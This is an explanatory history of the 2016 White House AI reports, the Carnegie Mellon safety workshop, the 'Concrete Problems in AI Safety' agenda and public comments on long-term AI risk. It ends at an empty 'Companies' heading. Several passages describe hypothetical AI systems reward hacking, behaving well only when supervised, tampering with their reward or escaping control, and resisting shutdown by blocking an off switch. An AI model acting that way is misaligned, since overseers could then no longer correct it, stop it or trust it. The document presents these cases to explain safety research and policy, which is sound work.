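# The 2016 White House AI reports and long-term AI safety in the national AI research plan

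## How the White House came to study AI in 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House under President Barack Obama released two documents on artificial intelligence (AI). The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) ("the 2016 report") surveyed the technology and its uses and made recommendations to federal agencies. The same council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) ("the 2016 plan") set seven priorities for federally funded AI research. Both dealt mostly with near-term matters such as self-driving cars, jobs, biased data and the supply of trained researchers. Each also had a short passage on machines that might one day improve themselves or far outstrip human intelligence, and on what to do about them in the meantime.

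### The institutions

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work. It advises the President on scientific and technical questions and helps the budget office review agencies' proposed research spending. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier White House arrangements for scientific advice. The office is small and borrows most of its people. By the end of the Obama years, it had about 70 fellows and staff on loan, roughly two-thirds of everyone there, according to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an overview for Congress (Blevins, 2023).

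The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) issued both documents. President Clinton created it by executive order in 1993 to coordinate science policy across the government. The President formally chairs this cabinet-level council, whose members include the Vice President, cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies that do a lot of science. But Blevins notes that the President and cabinet officials rarely attend, and that OSTP staff do the council's work with people from the agencies.

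In May 2016 OSTP chartered a new group inside the council, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the President's executive staff. They were to follow advances in AI, coordinate federal activity and advise on policy, and they developed the 2016 report. For the research plan they turned to an older part of the council, the Subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across agencies under a programme that Congress began in 1991. Several NITRD working groups touched on AI, but none was responsible for coordinating it. NITRD formed a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted the 2016 plan.

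An NSTC report gives the administration's judgment and advice. Courts can't enforce it as they can a law or regulation, and it has an effect only if agencies act on it and Congress votes the money. The task force wrote that the 2016 plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies or set policy on the research or use of AI. Agencies would continue to pursue their own priorities within their own budgets, while keeping the overall research consistent with the plan.

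The money for AI research was in those budgets, and the council has no appropriation of its own. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, mostly through the military research agency DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and a few others. Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, trace this scattered system to the way science agencies multiplied during and just after the Second World War. They report that in May 2023 the government's auditors were still urging OSTP to develop ways of tracking progress across agencies. So when a subject appeared in the 2016 plan, officials thought it needed research, but nobody had necessarily funded any.

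### AI in 2016 and the terms in use

The officials could point to fast gains since about 2010 in machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. The most striking results came from deep learning, which uses networks of simple units stacked in layers, sometimes more than a hundred. In an image-recognition system, the first layer picks out simple patterns, the second finds patterns among those patterns, and so on. The best program's error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. The National Science and Technology Council wrote in the 2016 report that the success of very large networks had surprised some experts.

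In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Se-dol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. In the 2016 plan, the task force listed this win among the milestones at which AI first surpassed people, after chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and image and speech recognition in 2015. It thought that such milestones were coming faster. It also used AlphaGo to show how far AI still had to go, since the program could play only Go without extensive re-engineering. AlphaGo also needed far more practice than a human master, who plays a few thousand practice games. A person would need hundreds of years to play as many games as AlphaGo had trained on.

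AlphaGo was therefore an example of narrow AI, the officials' term for systems that do one kind of task, such as translating, recognising images or playing a game. They contrasted narrow AI with general AI, which in the 2016 report meant a "notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. In the 2016 plan, the task force emphasised flexibility, describing a general system as one that would apply what it had learned in one domain to another, as people do. Both groups thought general AI was decades away.

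Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human intelligence. The council's 2016 report described how some people expect it to come about. Engineers would give a sufficiently intelligent AI the task of developing a better one, people would use that one to make a better one still, and machines would soon far surpass humans. The 2016 plan uses a related term, recursive self-improvement, for an AI system making substantial changes to its own software, which may enable further changes.

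The idea of a machine far more intelligent than people was old, but it had only recently reached a wide public, through the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control such a machine once they had built it, and that a goal that looked harmless to its designers could lead it to do disastrous things. That same year, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

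Researchers who shared the worry spoke of value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its designers or users intend. Misaligned goals can be a problem even in systems that are not superintelligent. For example, if a company wants fewer accidents and rewards a system for lowering the number of accident reports, the system may do best by discarding reports. The task force listed this kind of failure in the 2016 plan as "goal misspecification" and attributed it to the difficulty of translating human goals into computer instructions.

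It is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced the White House. FedScoop, a government technology news site, noted that the project followed public talk of an "apocalyptic threat" from learning machines. On the forum LessWrong, under the post *White House announces a series of workshops on AI*, one reader asked what news had prompted the workshops, and a reply pointed to Bostrom's book and an open letter on AI, among other things. But Ed Felten, the deputy U.S. chief technology officer who announced the project, gave different reasons. In the text that Robohub reprinted in *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), he cited a series of breakthroughs, uses in medicine, education and transport, and risks that ran "from jobs and the economy to safety and regulatory questions". He came closest to the long-term worry when he remarked that AI systems can behave in surprising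 ways, which makes complex technologies harder to predict and control. The council first acknowledged in October, in the 2016 report, that recent statements by influential industry leaders had drawn attention to fears of superintelligence.

### From May to December

On 3 May 2016, Felten announced that OSTP would co-host four public workshops and that officials would draw on them for a public report later that year. The new Subcommittee was to hold its first meeting the following week. Fortune (2016) covered the announcement the same day and named lost jobs and autonomous weapons as the dangers.

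Official texts from 2016 give the number of workshops as either four or five, because OSTP later counted an extra event held at Stanford University during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit.

| Date (2016) | Place | OSTP's co-hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | University of Washington, National Economic Council | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium | Uses of AI for social good |
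| 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University | Technology, safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | New York University, National Economic Council | Social and economic effects |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Most of the programme dealt with the near future. The New York workshop's title, as given in Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), specified social and economic implications "in the Near-Term", and the organisers asked speakers to look five to ten years ahead.

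Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, described the first two workshops for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks from technology. In Seattle, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni opened by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with general AI and that current effort should go to issues like jobs and privacy. When an audience member asked about this, Etzioni conceded that software would behave in more unexpected ways as it grew more complex. Conn thought the exchange set the tone for the day. Other speakers worried about programs whose decisions nobody can explain and about who controls personal data. The Washington workshop was more cheerful, with talks on traffic lights that anticipate traffic and algorithms that help rangers stop poachers, although bias came up repeatedly. The AI researcher Tom Dietterich pointed out that police patrol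 where they expect to find criminals, so a program that learns from their records reflects the same expectation. The later Pittsburgh workshop was the first to treat safety as its own subject.

Work on the second document, a research plan, was already under way by the time of the Pittsburgh workshop. On 15 June the Subcommittee had directed NITRD to write it. The Subcommittee wanted clear priorities, a larger supply of AI researchers, and federal money spent where industry was unlikely to invest. This last instruction gave the task force a reason to look at distant problems. The Subcommittee, which was writing about policy, had no such reason. The task force assumed that companies would spend increasing amounts on AI but would neglect research whose benefits they could not keep to themselves, which economists call the underinvestment problem of public goods. Research that would not be profitable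 for years was therefore an obvious candidate for federal funding.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked for public comment. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared on 27 June, with a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words per response. It listed eleven topics. The third, after law and the public good, was "the safety and control issues for AI". The list did not name general AI or superintelligence. Felten and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, published the 161 responses on 6 September (Felten and Lyons, 2016).

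The White House released the two documents on 12 October, the day before Obama hosted a conference in Pittsburgh on the next fifty years of science and technology. The letter at the front of the 2016 plan is dated 13 October, but the White House described a single release of a report and its companion in its announcement, which beSpacific reposted.

The Executive Office of the President published a third document, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), on 20 December, as the council had recommended in October. In it, economists and policy staff examined how AI would affect work. They cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, mostly those of lower-paid and less-educated workers, and they proposed investment in AI, education and training, and a stronger safety net. The range is too wide to be of much use,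 and the White House's summary of the report conceded that specific predictions were impossible. General AI came up only in the covering letter. In October John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the U.S. chief technology officer, had signed a letter that called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. In December they and three colleagues called it "unlikely", without explaining the change.

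### Two answers on long-term risk

In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its 2016 research plan listed "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the subjects that needed additional investment. The same subcommittee developed the report and ordered the plan.

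Outside groups found different things to like. The privacy group EPIC quoted a passage on open and governable systems in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on the dangers of superintelligence, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), though it might have been expected to object. The administration may have thought the danger too remote to act on but serious enough to study, or its officials may have given conflicting answers about it on the same day.

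## The Pittsburgh workshop on AI safety and control

The workshop at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh was the only one OSTP co-hosted in 2016 that was mainly about safety. On Monday 27 June, the university held a technical meeting, co-sponsored by its computer security group, to prepare for the public workshop. The university and OSTP held the public workshop on Tuesday 28 June, with 17 invited speakers. Felten spoke on both days, and one attendee described the event as his brainchild.

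The organisers thought doubts about safety had become the main thing holding AI back. On the event's web page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they reported that some experts considered safety more important to AI's future than better algorithms. Their example was a self-driving car getting through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The problem gets harder if the car's software changes as it learns, and harder still if the car must deal with other systems that are also learning. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, quoted organiser William Scherlis, who saw a "window of opportunity" to build safety into ordinary engineering practice while the field was still forming.

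Carnegie Mellon University (2016) published this programme:

| Day | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Context | William Scherlis (Carnegie Mellon), Ed Felten (OSTP), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| 27 June | Perspective | Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon), Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) |
| 27 June | Focus | Dario Amodei (Google Brain), Claire Le Goues (Carnegie Mellon), Robert Rahmer (IARPA) |
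| 28 June | Applications, safety requirements, big ideas | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), John Launchbury (DARPA), Jason Matheny (IARPA), Andrew Grotto (National Security Council) |
| 28 June | Algorithms, intrinsic safety, explanations, evaluations | Claire Tomlin (UC Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Emma Brunskill (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Littman (Brown) |
| 28 June | Mathematical models and reasoning | Jeannette Wing (Microsoft), Kathleen Fisher (Tufts), Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon), Sarah Loos (Google) |
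| 28 June | Systems and safety engineering | Mike Wagner (Carnegie Mellon), Drew Bagnell (Uber), Reid Simmons (National Science Foundation), Brian Murray (ZF), Doug Schmidt (Vanderbilt) |

One attendee, who was interested in long-term risk, posted notes on many of the talks. The attendee picked out points relevant to that interest and warned that this made superintelligence seem to come up more often than it did. The attendee's impressions of the audience came from watching it and from talking to about a dozen people with no ties to groups working on extreme risks. There were 70 to 100 people in the room at a time. The notes seem more reliable on the content of the talks, since the notes on Amodei's talk closely match a recording of it.

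### Accidents and public fear

Most speakers discussed systems that were in use or soon would be, especially self-driving cars and medical software. They wanted to prevent accidents because accidents hurt people and also, the attendee gathered, because one might frighten the public and lead to a loss of funding for AI research. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, expected AI to save many lives soon, but he thought that the public would overlook hundreds of lives saved and that any accident could lead to a freeze on research. He was speaking about the next 12 to 24 months.

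On the second day, Andrew Grotto, the senior director of cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, compared AI with genetically modified crops in Europe in the 1990s. He said the crops offered large economic and health benefits, but Europeans paid attention to a few health incidents, lost trust in governments and producers, and never grew the crops widely. He concluded that nobody should assume the public will see the benefits of a new technology. In the discussion afterwards, someone pointed out that farmers who feared for their livelihoods had also opposed the crops, and that workers who feared automation might oppose AI too. Grotto later wrote an essay on the comparison, *Genetically Modified Organisms*. Its abstract uses terms that fit AI about as well as the crops, describing a promising technology that most scientists think is safe but some commentators think could cause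 planet-wide catastrophes.

The comparison depends on the public being wrong about the danger. The attendee objected that Moore's and Grotto's approach made sense only if worries about long-term safety were completely unfounded. That objection goes too far, since fewer accidents would be good either way. But an engineer who mainly fears bad publicity in the next year or two has little reason to study a failure that may be decades away.

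### Failures that nobody has listed

The National Science and Technology Council also included Moore's proposal for catching failures in its 2016 report. He argued that because people can't see how a trained system reaches its answers, developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and build specialised tests for each. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that had done well in tests on photos in general but labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". It thought that tests specifically on faces, with people checking some of the results, could have prevented the error.

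Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was more concerned with "unknown unknowns", the failures that nobody has thought to list. He suggested combining several models and investigating any problem that appeared in one of them. Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, distinguished errors within a system's model of the world from problems caused by things the model leaves out. A car may misjudge a pedestrian's distance, for example, or meet something on the road that its designers never considered. For the second kind of problem, he recommended broader models, several models running in parallel, and creative searches for flaws, though he accepted that such a search can find many problems without showing that none are left. He also wanted systems to hold more than one description of the same concept, so that they would be less likely to overlook something important. A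 system might, for instance, identify an object by its owner as well as its purpose.

Mathematical proof gives more certainty than testing, and Moore said that attempting a proof often exposes unsafe cases. But Sarah Loos of Google pointed out that proving an AI system safe can take a very large amount of computation, because the system can behave in so many ways.

Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, named four requirements for AI systems: verification, validation, security and control. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification describes what people actually need. Security concerns protection against attackers, and control concerns people's ability to direct or stop a running system. Matheny was especially interested in rare, high-stakes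 events, where intelligence analysts need a lot of help but have little data to train a system. He invited anyone to submit research proposals, including proposals for small studies that might take his agency "from disbelief to doubt".

### Goals and the "elephant in the room"

Even a well-tested system can do harm if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Moore described a self-driving car that could slightly improve its driver's chance of survival by hitting a deer. Someone would have to specify in the software how many deer a person is worth. In the discussion after Horvitz's talk, participants observed that people often dislike the results of the trade-offs they claim to want.

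Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute took this problem furthest. He thought that a system whose values differed slightly from human values on even one parameter could produce a very bad outcome, because the parameters of a machine-learning system don't correspond strictly to the things people care about. He also considered instrumental subgoals, which a system adopts because they help with its main goal, an important issue for systems too complex for people to understand. For example, a system might seek more computing power, which helps with almost any task, or try to avoid being switched off, which would keep it from finishing its task. He added that a system exploring an open world may learn about itself, and could then tamper with its own reward or escape control.

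The audience listened politely to Mallah but asked him no questions in the panel that followed. One attendee suspected that some people had dismissed him as part of the superintelligence camp. However, the next speaker, Tom Mitchell, credited Mallah with the point that the standard tests before release do not work for learning systems.

Horvitz had already raised superintelligence by name that day in his talk, *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He called it the "elephant in the room" and amused the audience by noting that some people had come because of it. He told scientists to engage with the public's concerns and reminded them that some experts were worried too, but he did not say whether he agreed with those experts.

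### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, a researcher at Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, had published a paper with collaborators from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI company OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. Designers give a machine-learning system an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. They may write down the wrong formula, or they may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. Even with the right formula, a system may do harm because its training did not prepare it for the conditions in which it is used. It may also do harm while it is learning, for example in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things out to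 learn which actions earn it the most reward.

The paper divides these failures into five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary cleaning robot. One is avoiding negative side effects. If the robot gets points only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the vase doesn't affect its score. Its designers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room may contain thousands of other things the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for change. The simplest version measures the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its original state, $s_0$, and subtracts more points as the distance grows. But a robot with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing the room. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had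 stood still. This can also go wrong, because standing still may be dangerous if the robot is already carrying something heavy.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one that earns points for cleaning up can make messes to clean. Economists know a version of this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. For example, if designers reward a robot for using bleach because it normally uses more when it cleans more, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Among other defences, Amodei and colleagues suggested the trip wire, a deliberate weak spot that alerts engineers if the system exploits it. They conceded that a sufficiently capable system might notice the trip wire and do something less obvious instead.

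Another problem is scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it would be impractical if it asked about every object, so it has to learn what people want from a small number of answers. To study this, Amodei and colleagues proposed a form of reinforcement learning in which the system sees its reward only a small fraction of the time, while researchers still judge it on its whole performance. The system would have to find signs of success that are easier to observe, such as the absence of visible dirt, and learn when to trust them.

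Safe exploration concerns the risks of learning by trial and error. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A robot helicopter that learns to fly this way may crash and be destroyed before it has learned.

The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. For example, a system that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals may do damage if it uses them in an office. The data have distribution $p_0$ in training and $p^*$ in use. If the relation between an input $x$ and the correct answer $y$ stays the same, so that $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, engineers can correct for a different mix of inputs by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. But the weights become unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. Engineers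 also can't test whether the relation has stayed the same, so a system that depends on this assumption may fail without warning.

Amodei and colleagues also wanted systems to recognise unfamiliar conditions and act more cautiously in them. In an interview that August, Amodei applied this to the "gorilla" captions. He blamed training photos that showed mostly white people, and argued that the program should have been able to detect that an image was unfamiliar. The council had called for more tests of the program, but Amodei's remedy could work even for failures that no tester had anticipated, though in 2016 it was still a research problem.

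The paper set out a research agenda and reported no new experiments. Within days, people at OpenAI implemented a couple of its ideas in software for testing learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined three of the five problems alongside real-world cases, focusing on aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

### Long-term risk as an extreme kind of accident

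*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and his co-authors, did not base its case on superintelligence, because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios led to needless and imprecise speculation. But Amodei gave his own view at the end of his Pittsburgh talk, which had the same title, since everyone else seemed to be mentioning the subject. He described long-term concerns as "extreme versions of accident risk". His example was a well-known thought experiment in which a machine that makes paper clips takes over the world to make more. He thought it was too early to work on such systems directly, because he did not know what they would look like. He argued instead for a principled and general approach to the safety of today's systems.

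Amodei's former boss, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei largely agreed, but replied that people could and should study overpopulation on Earth, and that what they learned might one day apply to Mars.

Amodei explained his reasons at greater length in the August interview, published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that his disagreement with people who worried about superintelligence was mostly tactical. He thought they might be right about extreme scenarios, but he wanted to work on problems he could test, so that he could learn from each experiment which part of an idea was wrong. A year later, jefftk (2017) reported in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* that Amodei thought the research most valuable for AI safety also had substantial value for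 solving present problems.

All this depends on whether powerful systems will fail in the same ways as weak ones. There is some reason to think they will, since a wrong objective is still wrong when a more capable system pursues it. But Amodei's method also needs failures that people can survive and learn from. He and his co-authors noted that engineers could often correct reward hacking without much harm in the relatively simple systems of 2016, but they expected it to become more severe in systems that acted over longer periods. Their doubts about trip wires suggest a similar problem, since a defence that works on a weak system may fail on one that can recognise it.

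The council made a similar argument in the 2016 report. It wrote that the best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks was to attack "the less extreme risks already seen today" while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Like Amodei, it treated present and distant dangers as differing largely in degree.

The officials knew Amodei's work, because they named him as a workshop speaker and quoted his list of five problems in full. But they cited nobody for their line on long-term risk, and he was not the only person to hold such a view. At the same workshop Claire Le Goues, who works on software bugs, said that "before we talk about Skynet we should focus on problems that we already have", referring to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. The council also wanted research on longer-term capabilities, whereas Amodei then considered direct work on superintelligent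 systems premature. It discussed the cleaning robot 25 pages after superintelligence, as an example of machines that lack common sense, without connecting the two. The council's line may resemble Amodei's view because of his talk, or because many researchers shared that view.

### What the room thought

The attendee thought most people at the workshop did not take long-term risk seriously. Felten thought a "robot apocalypse" was unlikely. A government contractor who had heard Mallah speak told the attendee that he was glad the government was not worried about superintelligence. Someone asked John Launchbury of DARPA whether countries racing to build advanced AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". The audience laughed, and Launchbury answered "fast and secure".

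The attendee had expected opinion to be more divided and blamed the press, suspecting that most researchers had learned of the idea from bad newspaper articles quoting Musk and Hawking. This was largely a guess. The attendee wrote that none of the sceptics seemed familiar with the research on controlling advanced AI, but admitted in reply to a reader to not having asked them about it.

Conn, who worked for the Future of Life Institute and so shared the attendee's concern, watched all four main workshops and also noticed speakers insisting that long-term AI needed no attention yet. Conn added that the same speakers went on to discuss control, transparency and bias, which would matter in more advanced systems too. Some of the disagreement may have been about whether there was anything useful to do. Oren Etzioni, who had argued in Seattle that there was plenty of time to deal with general AI,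 said of Amodei and his co-authors, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought that sceptics like Etzioni had objected mainly to the vagueness of earlier warnings.

In a panel on what the government should do, nobody was willing to call for rules on how companies design AI systems. The panellists preferred that the government guide developers, work with them, and set standards for certification. Such standards can be strict if a company needs a certificate to sell its product, but the attendee recorded no discussion of whether certification should be compulsory.

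### AI safety engineering

In the 2016 report, the council drew on the workshop for a short passage on what it called AI safety engineering. Speakers had repeatedly asked for closer ties between AI researchers and the engineers who make aircraft, power plants and bridges safe. Those engineers have long experience of managing and explaining risk. They also know how to build a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

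The council thought AI, and machine learning in particular, could still be "as much art as science". Citing a 1990 article by the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw, it described how engineering fields typically develop. Talented amateurs first work from intuition. Later, skilled practitioners follow accepted rules of thumb and make products for sale, and eventually trained professionals work from established theory. The council expected AI systems to become more predictable and secure as the field matured in this way.

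In Recommendation 19, the council therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies to "continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering". It gave federal agencies no task there, whereas in Recommendation 16 it told agencies that use AI in important decisions about individuals to take extra care that their systems were effective and fair. In the same chapter the council wrote that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it was safe and controllable, but it left the professions to work out how to meet that demanding standard.

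AI safety researchers could not simply borrow the methods of older fields. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that safety engineering for ordinary software is not enough on its own for AI because it relies on a control structure that people have explicitly programmed. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues admired researchers who had used mathematical proof to verify the federal collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but noted that such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning.

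## What the public told the White House

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information that let people who had not spoken at the workshops advise officials. OSTP wanted to recommend directions for research, and it invited consumers, academics, companies and charitable foundations to help. One of the request's eleven topics was safety and control, and another was the most important research gaps to fill "to advance this field and benefit the public". People who worried about advanced AI could describe the danger under the first and ask for research money under the second.

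### Who answered

Anybody could respond. The full release, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes responses from Google, Boeing, two MIT professors, a truck driver who feared losing their job, an NVIDIA employee asking where to send documents, and a "Master Yoda" of the Jedi Order. Some people wrote in two or three times, so the 161 responses came from fewer than 161 people and organisations.

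Many people brought up advanced AI without being asked about it. Of the first 97 responses, 24 discuss general or human-level AI, superintelligence, or machines taking over. At least seven later responses do too, so the total is at least 31 out of 161. This count includes a man who asked whether officials had seen *Terminator*, and six of the 24 responses from the first group raised the subject mainly to play it down. MIRI published excerpts from 14 responses that dealt with safety and long-term outcomes. Eleven of those 14 discuss advanced AI, so the selection makes the subject look much more prominent than it was.

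Most people wrote about other things, such as jobs, medicine, education and access to data. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, was optimistic about AI but thought the government must act quickly to prepare for its effects on work, schooling and policy. Henry Claypool, who works on disability policy, asked officials not to let "a long list of fears" dominate the discussion. He thought people with disabilities and chronic illnesses had the most to gain from AI and were the least likely to be heard.

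### Researchers who worried about the long term

In MIRI's main submission, Nate Soares feared that advanced systems would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals differed from what people had intended or had unforeseen consequences. He distinguished this from the worry in films that machines will become conscious and rebel. He thought research could produce much stronger guarantees about advanced systems than many people believed possible, and he wanted to bring together specialists in machine learning, proving software correct, and the mathematics of idealised decision-makers to develop them.

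His colleague Andrew Critch told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that value alignment was the most pressing problem in AI research that people were likely to neglect. Surveys of experts gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for superhuman AI, and he thought a new research field would take so long to build that work had to start immediately. He welcomed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a way to begin with present systems, but he thought that some serious problems "will not be apparent in near-term technologies". This is an objection to relying on the approach Amodei had defended in Pittsburgh.

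Critch gave the example of two AI systems that might cooperate with or threaten each other without exchanging messages, if each could simulate the other or prove theorems about what the other would do. Game theorists usually study players who can't do this, so their results may not apply. Engineers could fix every fault in a cleaning robot without encountering this problem.

Critch also thought machine-learning researchers had picked up a bad habit of building something to see what happens, because that is often quicker than working out in advance what it will do. He wanted the people who would build general AI to learn to think like computer security specialists, who spend much of their time trying to break their own systems.

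The Future of Life Institute sent two responses. In one, Anthony Aguirre made an economic argument similar to the one the task force used for the 2016 plan. He observed that AI research now paid for itself, because it led to valuable products that attracted more investment. But he argued that safety and ethics research could be underfunded if it fell outside what companies and most academics were studying, even where the public had a strong interest in it. Aguirre listed 18 subjects that needed more funding, from formal verification to "abstract reasoning about superior agents".

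Richard Mallah, who had spoken in Pittsburgh, wrote the institute's other response. He told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that at least 5 percent of AI funding should go to making systems robust, interpretable, safe and aligned with human values. Five percent of the $1.1 billion that the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015 would have been about $55 million. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville estimated that about 10,000 scientists worldwide were building intelligent machines, and only about 100 were working full-time on safety. He was most afraid of people who would make a malevolent AI on purpose, and he listed safety researchers trying to justify their funding among those who might.

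In a passage that MIRI excerpted, Huw Price of Cambridge recalled how the statistician I. J. Good had tried decades earlier to estimate the value of an "ultraintelligent machine". Good used the economist John Maynard Keynes as his unit. Someone had put Keynes's value to the British economy at £100 billion, and Good guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be enormously good or bad.

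Nearly all these people wanted the government to fund something, but Gordon Irlam, who ran a small charitable foundation, wanted it to be more willing to stop funding research. He told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that the world had made enough transistors in 2014 to imitate 540,000 human brains, assuming 5,400 transistors per neuron, as in an IBM chip modelled on the brain. People lacked the brain's wiring diagram. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, was spending $100 million on a project to map a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and learn from its algorithms. Irlam estimated that if such work succeeded, a machine as intelligent as a person might cost 70 cents an hour to run by 2040. He asked the government to fund this kind of brain research, which had no medical purpose, only if it could be sure that the benefits outweighed the risks.

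Irlam's forecast depends on a guess that brain tissue repeats one simple circuit, so that understanding a cubic millimetre would provide most of what is needed to understand the whole brain. His proposal was also unusual because it made sense only if the danger from superintelligence was real. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could still have supported most of the research that Soares or Aguirre wanted.

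### The Future of Humanity Institute's four topics

Nick Bostrom responded for the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, and for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI strategy. He told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that four research topics were "shovel ready", a term usually used for building projects that can start as soon as they are funded. The topics were scalable oversight, reward hacking, interruptibility and value learning. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also included the first two among its five problems.

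**Scalable oversight.** Bostrom asked how to make sure a learning system still behaves as intended when human feedback becomes rare or stops. A system might do well in the cases people check and badly in the rest, and its supervisors would see only the good results. The aim is a system that behaves as it would under close supervision even when nobody is checking.

**Interruptibility.** A system that maximises its future reward has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. Suppose a robot expects to earn 100 more points if it keeps working and none once someone switches it off, and that it loses one point for blocking the switch. It gets 99 points if it blocks the switch and none otherwise, so it has a reason to resist even if nobody designed it to try to survive. Its designers could give it points for being switched off, but if they gave slightly too many, it would have a reason to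 get itself switched off. Bostrom's institute had just published work with DeepMind on the problem. He wanted people to be able to halt even a highly capable system in an emergency.

Bostrom described reward hacking as the problem of algorithms that pursue their objective very literally and arrive at destructive solutions. One example is a cleaning robot that makes messes so it can clean them up. Greater ability can make this worse, since a system that evaluates more plans is more likely to find one its designers overlooked.

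**Value learning.** Here the designers would not write the objective by hand. The system would watch what people do and work out what they want, without asking them. In statistical terms, it would judge how likely each possible set of preferences $v$ is, given the actions $a$ that it has seen:

$$P(v \mid a) \propto P(a \mid v)\,P(v)$$

$P(v)$ is how plausible those preferences seemed beforehand, and $P(a \mid v)$ is the chance that someone who held them would act this way. To calculate that chance, the system needs a theory of how people make mistakes. If it assumes that everyone is perfectly rational, it will infer that a smoker who keeps failing to quit doesn't want to quit. Bostrom therefore asked specifically about users who are not perfectly rational. He thought that progress on value learning would also ease some of the other problems, which arise partly because objectives are so hard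 to specify precisely.

He named six researchers who could advise the officials, including Amodei, and suggested they contact the Open Philanthropy Project, which already had experience funding such work. He also wanted the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI to consult groups that study where the technology might lead.

### Companies

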